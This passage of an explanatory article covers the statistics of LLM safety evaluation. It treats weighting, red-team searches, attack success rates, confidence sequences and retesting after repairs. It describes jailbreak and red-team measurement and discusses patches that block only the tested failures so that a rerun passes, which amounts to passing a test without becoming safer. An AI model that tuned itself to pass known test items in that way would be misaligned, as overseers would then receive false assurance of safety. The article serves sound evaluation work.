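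The F1 estimates themselves were much closer to the truth, with typical errors of 0 to 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when the benign transactions were drawn uniformly. The intervals are wide because the sample could have missed many false alarms. Nitarach and colleagues use a hypergeometric interval for each stratum and divide the 5% allowance for error among 15 counts (three strata for each of five versions of a program). Under that rule, a program with no false alarms among 713 drawn transactions could still have about 3,000 in the whole stratum. Across three strata, it could have about 9,000, compared with 1,251 illicit transactions. The finite population correction barely narrows these intervals, because 713 is only 0.2% of a stratum.

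The weights are essential because a program that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3% on the 3,753 selected transactions but 0.12% on the full set. The seven language models that Nitarach and colleagues tested had weighted precision close to that of flagging everything.

### Prompts with unequal chances

Strata are a special case of a more general method. A prompt's inclusion probability, πᵢ, is its chance of entering the sample. As long as the team knows this probability for each prompt it runs, and every prompt on the list has some chance, it can estimate the failure rate by dividing each result by its probability:

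estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the prompts tested

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A prompt with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, because it stands for itself and four others like it that the draw would usually miss.

Suppose a list has three prompts, A, B and C, and that A and B fail, so the true failure rate is 67%. A team always runs A, then tosses a coin to decide whether to run B or C, so the inclusion probabilities are 1, ½ and ½.

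| Prompts tested | Share of tested prompts that fail | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | (1 + 2)/3 = 100% |
| A and C | 50% | (1 + 0)/3 = 33% |
| Average | 75% | 67% |

The unweighted share is too high on average because A, which fails, is always in the sample. The weighted estimate is right on average, but either single result is far off in a sample this small.

When prompts have unequal chances of being tested, a single factor of 1 − f no longer works. The variance formula that Kawano and colleagues use multiplies each prompt's contribution by its own 1 − πᵢ, where πᵢ is that prompt's chance of being tested. A prompt that is certain to be tested adds nothing to the variance, and the same is true of a stratum tested in full. If every prompt has the same chance, the formula reduces to (1 − f)s²/n.

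Ignoring unequal chances of selection can make an estimated error rate badly wrong. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested DistilBERT, a small language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. On one set of 1,821 texts, it was wrong 7.75% of the time. Simple random samples of 200 contained about 16 or 17 errors, as expected. One method that used the model's confidence to guide the draw found 70 errors in 200 tests, a raw error rate of 35%. Finding more errors helps a developer who wants examples to fix, but the results must be weighted to correct for the unequal chances before they can be used to estimate the model's error rate. Even with weighting, unequal chances did not reliably improve the estimates, and simple random sampling was often among the most accurate methods.

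Sometimes nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. Human reviewers of a deployed system often see the conversations that users complained about, for example. Kawano and colleagues imitated this with 68,371 answers that users had rated for satisfaction. They selected answers that the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates were biased, and the bias remained as the sample grew. The intervals became narrower around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%. (Probabilities that change during the test, as results come in, need methods of their own.)

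### Weighting by real use

Suppose one of the 1,000 queries that nurses can send to the hospital tool makes up 30% of its traffic. It still counts as only one in a thousand in the listed-prompt failure rate. If it fails, at least 30% of the answers that nurses receive are wrong, even if the other 999 all pass.

The hospital therefore needs a usage-weighted failure rate, in which each prompt counts according to its share of traffic, uᵢ. The estimate from a sample is

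usage-weighted failure rate = sum of uᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the prompts tested

The traffic share weights each prompt by how much it matters to the hospital, and the inclusion probability corrects for how the team drew the sample.

A team can test most of the prompts and still cover much less of the traffic. Suppose one query makes up 30% of traffic, the other 999 share the remaining 70% equally, and the team draws 900 of the 1,000 at random. There is a one in ten chance that the draw leaves out the common query, in which case the team has tested 90% of the prompts but only 63% of the traffic. Without relying on the random draw, it could then say only that the usage-weighted failure rate lies somewhere in a range 37 percentage points wide.

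Leaving the common query to the random draw makes the estimate imprecise. If the query fails, it adds 0.3/0.9, or 33 points, to the estimate when it is in the sample and nothing when it isn't. Its average contribution is the correct 30 points, but this one query gives the estimate a standard error of 10 points. The team should instead always run the common query and draw 899 of the others at random, which keeps the total at 900 tests. If 10% of the others fail, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points.

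In general, the team should sort the list by traffic, test all the most common prompts, and sample from the rest. If a few dozen prompts account for most of the traffic, testing them may reveal more about what users experience than testing hundreds of rare ones. But traffic is a poor guide to rare, catastrophic failures, because a single answer can cause serious harm.

Another option is to draw from the tool's log of past queries, which makes each prompt's chance of selection proportional to how often it was used. The failure rate among the drawn queries then estimates the usage-weighted rate without further weights. But the units are now queries rather than prompts, so a sample of 900 from a log of a million has a sampling fraction of 0.09%, and the correction makes almost no difference. If each prompt always passes or always fails, it is better to run all 1,000 prompts and weight them by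 their counts in the log, which gives the exact failure rate for the whole log.

The traffic shares may be out of date, since a new ward or a change of medicine could alter the mix of queries after the log was recorded. The right shares also depend on who is using the tool. Siska and colleagues point out that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of real use, and that the relevant distribution differs from one use to another. Two hospitals with the same tool and the same 1,000 test results could therefore have quite different usage-weighted failure rates.

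Weights can't make up for prompts that are missing from the list. Kaur notes that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real traffic unless something links the test prompts to that traffic, since all the failures could be among requests the test hardly covers. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries reflect ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type.

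## Red-team searches, adaptive sampling and retests

Weighting can correct for uneven sampling only if the team knows each prompt's chance of selection. A red team's search has no such known chances, because its members run the prompts they expect to fail and skip the rest. The failures they find are real, but they don't show how often the skipped prompts would fail.

### What a search leaves unknown

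Suppose a red team reads the list of 1,000 prompts, runs the 500 that look most likely to fail, and finds 40 failures. Assume again that each prompt always passes or always fails and that the grading is correct. At least 40 prompts on the list fail, and at most 540 do, so the failure rate is between 4% and 54%.

The 8% failure rate among the 500 can reasonably be treated as an upper limit for the whole list only if the testers, who took the worst-looking prompts first, were good at guessing which prompts fail. Suppose none of them can read one of the five languages, so they skipped its 200 prompts, and the chatbot fails on half of those. The list then has at least 140 failing prompts, or 14%, and the testers could not tell this from the search results.

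Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove the general point in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study searches that select documents for people to review, as in a lawsuit, and ask how many relevant documents the search missed. Their proof compares two collections that match in the searched part, one of which has only relevant documents in the unsearched part. A method that uses only labels from the searched part has the same data in both cases, so it must give the same upper limit. To be valid for any collection, that limit must allow for every unsearched document being relevant. For the red team, that means allowing for 500 more failures.

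A search can still be the right tool. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can misbehave and gives its developers examples to study. One failure is enough to show this. Problems arise when someone divides the failures by the attempts and compares the resulting rate with another team's.

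### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate always describes the attempts that a team made. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it estimates something beyond them only once the team has stated three things:

- a distribution over goals, meaning which harmful requests count and how much weight each one gets
- success criteria, which define the replies that count as unwanted behaviour
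- conditions, such as the testers' resources, their knowledge of the system and its settings

The team must also state how it combines several attempts at one goal into a single result. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The researchers had judged the most promising of 392 replies to each request for the first method, but only a single reply for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. The two percentages could therefore differ greatly even if the methods were equally effective per try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

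A complete prompt list supplies the distribution over goals. If each of the 1,000 prompts is a goal, weighted equally or by its share of traffic, it is clear which population the rate describes. The list doesn't specify how many tries a tester gets, which system prompt is in place, or whether a reply with a warning and half an answer is a failure.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as a goal. In the earlier example with 100 failing prompts, the chatbot failed on ten prompts in each of ten request types and on none in the other ten types. The attack success rate is 10% if each prompt is a goal, but 50% if each request type is a goal and its 50 prompts are 50 tries at it.

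A list can also contain prompts that the success criteria don't fit. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published set of 160. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A census of such a list would give an exact count of answered prompts, but many of those answers would have little to do with safety.

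### Search first, then draw at random

The red team can count the 40 failures it found and still get a narrow interval for the failure rate of the whole list. After finishing its search, it sets aside the 500 prompts it has run and draws a random sample from the other 500.

Suppose it draws 400 of the 500 prompts that the search left out, and all 400 pass. If one of the 500 fails, the draw misses it 20% of the time. If two fail, the draw misses both 4.0% of the time. Because 4.0% is below 5%, the one-sided 95% upper limit is one more failure. With 95% confidence, then, the list has 40 or 41 failing prompts, a rate of 4.0% or 4.1%. This is the hypergeometric calculation for a clean sample.

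Had the 400 included four failures, the list would have at least 44 failing prompts, and the 95% upper limit would be 48.

Both designs compared here use 900 tests. If 40 of the 1,000 prompts on the list fail, a random draw of 900 will typically find 36 of them, and the upper limit will then be 44. The search does better because it runs every prompt in the part of the list where failures are common, which leaves sampling error only in the part where they are rare. If the testers' guesses had been poor, the search's limit would still have been valid, but its random draw from the rest of the list would have found more failures and the interval would have been wider.

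Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the part left out of the search the "excluded pool" and their limit a "certificate". Lawyers already use a version of the method, called elusion sampling, to check document searches. The same calculation also gives the minimum share of failures that the search found. The red team found 40 of at most 41 failures, or at least 97.6%. If it had found only one, the same clean draw would show only that it had found at least half.

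The team must set the boundary between the searched prompts and the rest before it looks at any result from the random draw. If a tester notices a failure in the draw and then runs ten similar prompts, those ten are part of a new search, and the team can't count them as random.

Choosing prompts more cleverly cannot avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum average number of prompts that any valid method must run if it reliably gives a good verdict when the search has missed nothing. The minimum applies even if the method chooses each prompt based on earlier results and uses every result from the searched part. To rule out even one missed failure among 500 prompts with 95% confidence, such a method must run about 475 of them on average, about as many as a simple random sample needs. As long as every prompt passes, an adaptive method has no differences in results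 to guide its next choice.

### Adaptive sampling with known probabilities

When failures are more common, the team can use earlier results to help choose the next prompt and still estimate a rate, if it controls the probability of selecting each prompt. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, by Wu, Nair and Candès, introduces a method of this kind called Factorized Active Querying. The method relies on older models' results on the same question bank.

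From those results, the method learns a set of numbers for each question, representing the abilities it requires, and a matching set for each older model. It starts by assuming that the new model resembles the older ones, and predicts its chance of success on every question. It then draws a question at random, with unequal probabilities. Early in the test, it favours questions whose answers would reveal most about the new model's abilities. Later, it favours questions with a predicted chance of success close to 50%, because those results are the hardest to predict. Every question always has some chance of being drawn. After each answer, the method updates its predictions and the selection probabilities.

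In terms of failures, each draw gives its own estimate of the rate:

estimate from one draw = average predicted failure rate + (result − prediction)/(N × q)

Here the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the prediction is the predicted chance of failure for the question drawn, and q is the method's probability of drawing that question. The final estimate is the average over all the draws. Poor predictions widen the interval, but the estimate is still right on average because dividing by q corrects for the unequal chances of being drawn, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

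Wu, Nair and Candès tested the method on about 2,200 models, using a separate 2,200 older models as the history. They used budgets of 2.5% to 25% of each question bank. With a complete history, the method was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions, and its 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage. The gain over the best alternative they tried was 1.8 to 2.4 times. When they kept only 0.1% of the historical results, most of the advantage disappeared.

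The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where 1,500 draws from the 12,032 questions gave the same precision as uniform sampling with 7,515. The 7,515 figure is converted from the variances at 1,500 questions, so it leaves out the extra precision that uniform sampling gains from the finite population correction as it covers more of the bank. With the correction, uniform sampling would need about 5,000 different questions to match.

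### Why the correction doesn't carry over

Factorized Active Querying draws with replacement, so it can select the same question more than once. Wu, Nair and Candès tried to prevent repeats by setting the probability of each used question to zero and rescaling the others, while keeping their original formulas. Coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, and the estimates hardly improved.

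Removing each prompt after use biases the estimate if the formula still uses the original draw probabilities. Suppose a list has two prompts, A, which fails, and B, which passes, so the true failure rate is 50%. The method predicts no failures and draws A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Drawing A gives an estimate of 1/(2 × 0.8), or 62.5%, and drawing B gives 0%. With replacement, the estimate averages 0.8 × 62.5%, which is the correct 50%. Without replacement, two draws always include both prompts, and the average of 62.5% and 0% is 31.25%, which is wrong even though the team has tested the whole list. The error arises because the formula divides by 0.8 or 0.2 on the second draw, when the remaining prompt has a probability of 1.

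The factor 1 − f applies to a simple random sample drawn without replacement, so the team can't just multiply an adaptive design's variance by it. An adaptive design that draws with replacement doesn't get this reduction because some of its draws only repeat known results. Even with equal probabilities, 900 draws with replacement from a list of 1,000 prompts would reach only about 594 different prompts. An adaptive design that draws without replacement does gain precision as fewer prompts remain untested, but its selection probabilities are unequal and change after every result, so it needs an estimator that accounts for them.

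This also limits where Factorized Active Querying is useful. In a further test, Wu, Nair and Candès compared it with an older method that used the same predictions but went through the bank once in a fixed order, deciding whether to test each question. Factorized Active Querying gave narrower intervals at small budgets, but the older method did better at larger ones, partly because it never repeats a question. A team that intends to run 90% of its list has little to gain from adaptive draws with replacement.

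### Stopping early

An evaluator may want to stop testing as soon as the results are clear enough. The intervals in the earlier sections don't allow this. The hypergeometric interval and the newer intervals of Shekhar and Ramdas, for example, have their stated coverage only at a sample size the team fixes in advance.

Suppose a company will release a chatbot if at most nine of the 1,000 prompts fail. A random sample of 258 prompts with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets this standard. If the sample includes a failure, the team might keep testing, recalculate the upper limit on the number of failing prompts after each one, and release the chatbot as soon as the limit falls to nine. That takes roughly 390 prompts with one failure and roughly 500 with two. A chatbot with ten failing prompts should be rejected, and each of these checks on its own would pass it no more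 than 5% of the time. But it has ten chances to pass, one for each failure count from zero to nine, and the probability that it passes at least once is about 23%.

A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. The team can therefore look as often as it likes and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a simple version for pass-or-fail results:

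1. Before the test, the team gives every possible number of failing prompts, M, a starting weight, such as equal weights for 0 to 1,000.
2. After each result, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. It drops any M whose weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less.

The values that remain form the interval. The method works for the same reason as the betting intervals described earlier. For the true M, the starting weight divided by the current weight behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the chance that it ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any starting weights above zero, provided the team chooses them before seeing results. The intervals are narrower when the starting weights favor values close to the true M and wider when they don't.

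In one of their examples, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the intervals for the two colours no longer overlap, so an observer can stop and conclude that most of the balls are green. If the observer keeps drawing, the intervals shrink to the exact totals at the thousandth ball.

Being able to stop testing at any time raises the upper limit on the number of failing prompts. If 900 prompts all pass, the limit is one for a single planned look and four for a confidence sequence with equal starting weights. With starting weights that imply an average failure rate of about 1% (a beta-binomial prior with parameters 1 and 100), the confidence sequence gives a limit of two.

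A team that needs only a few looks at the results can do better by planning them in advance. With three looks, it can split the 5% error allowance equally among them, and 900 prompts tested without a failure still give an upper limit of one failing prompt.

### The precedent of election audits

Election officials use the same kind of stopping rule to check a reported result against paper ballots. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes how to use confidence sequences for such a check, called a risk-limiting audit. In a contest between Alice and Bob that Alice reportedly won, the auditors score each ballot for Alice as 1, each ballot for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as ½. Alice really won if the average over all the ballots is above ½. The auditors draw ballots at random without replacement and calculate a lower limit for the average after each one. They stop and confirm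 the result if the limit rises above ½. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the full count determines the winner.

With a 5% risk limit, the audit confirms a wrong result at most 5% of the time. Officials can switch to a full count at any point without raising that risk.

The company could use the same rule for its chatbot. It would release the chatbot once the whole interval was at nine failures or below, and otherwise test the remaining prompts and count the failures. This is possible because the list is finite. But the audit depends on a trustworthy paper record, and a chatbot that answers differently each time has no such fixed record to count.

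### Adaptive draws that allow early stopping

*CELEUS* (2026) combines adaptive sampling without replacement and intervals that stay valid each time the results are checked. At each step, its estimator adds the known results, the predictions for the untested items, and a correction to the prediction for the newly drawn item. The correction is divided by the actual probability of drawing that item from those that remained. In the example of prompts A and B, the estimate at the second step is exactly 50%, whichever prompt came first.

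*CELEUS* reached a chosen precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods. This saves labeling and grading, since the method first runs the model on the whole pool.

*CELEUS* also separates the two failure rates. For a claim about the wider population, it adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool and assumes that the pool is a random sample from that population. If the team has 1,000 prompts and reserves half of its 5% error allowance for this step, the margin is ±4.7 points, no matter how many of the 1,000 it runs.

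Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built confidence sequences for the problem that Factorized Active Querying addresses and found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. The intervals narrow more slowly when predictions are wrong or selection probabilities are very uneven. Drawing a question that had a tiny chance of selection causes a huge correction, so the method has to stay conservative throughout in case that happens.

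### Retests after repairs

A red team usually passes the failures it finds to the developers, who try to fix them. Suppose the chatbot fails on 90 of 900 prompts drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and the developers add a filter that blocks exactly those 90. When the team reruns the 900, they all pass. The hypergeometric calculation would then put the upper limit at one failing prompt on the whole list. But the filter doesn't change the chatbot's responses to the 100 untested prompts, about ten of which probably still fail.

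The original 900 prompts were a fair sample of the list for the old version of the chatbot but not for the new one, because the developers treated them differently from the other 100. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state a general rule for their audits that labels used to design a system can't also be used to certify it. They apply the rule even to labels that show only whether a test was passed or failed, since that also gives information about where the problems are. The earlier comparison of the patched and old chatbots on the same 900 prompts is therefore sound for the whole list only if the developers made the patch without using those results.

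The team needs a fresh draw from the untested part. It can still count the rerun of the 900, which shows exactly how the new version behaves on those prompts, but only the other 100 can supply evidence about themselves. If the team draws 50 of them at random and all 50 pass, the 95% upper limit is four failing prompts among the 100. Together with the clean rerun, this gives a rate of at most 0.4% for the list. (A new random draw of 900 from the whole list would also be valid, because it would include about 90 of the 100.)

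If the fresh draw finds failures and the developers repair those too, the team has to draw again from the remaining untested prompts. Each round leaves fewer of them and gives a chatbot that should fail another chance to pass. If that chance is 5% per round, the chatbot has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. The company can keep the total chance to 5% or less by setting a maximum number of rounds in advance and dividing the 5% among them.

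Like a targeted repair, training the next model on the 900 test prompts and their approved answers may help it do well on those prompts without making it any safer on the other 100. The team should therefore keep a random part of the list away from the developers and out of anything it publishes. To learn whether a repair extends to new types of request, the team should hold back whole types, because a held-back prompt that differs from a training prompt by only a few words is an easy test.

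A census still gives the correct failure rate for the listed prompts after the whole list has entered the training data. The hospital tool can send only those 1,000 prompts, so the hospital needs no other rate, and a model trained to answer all of them correctly is a better model. The developers of the free-text chatbot have prepared it for the listed prompts but not for the requests that users will make up, so even the uncorrected interval of ±2.0 points no longer describes the wider population. The team has to write or collect new prompts to estimate that population's failure rate.
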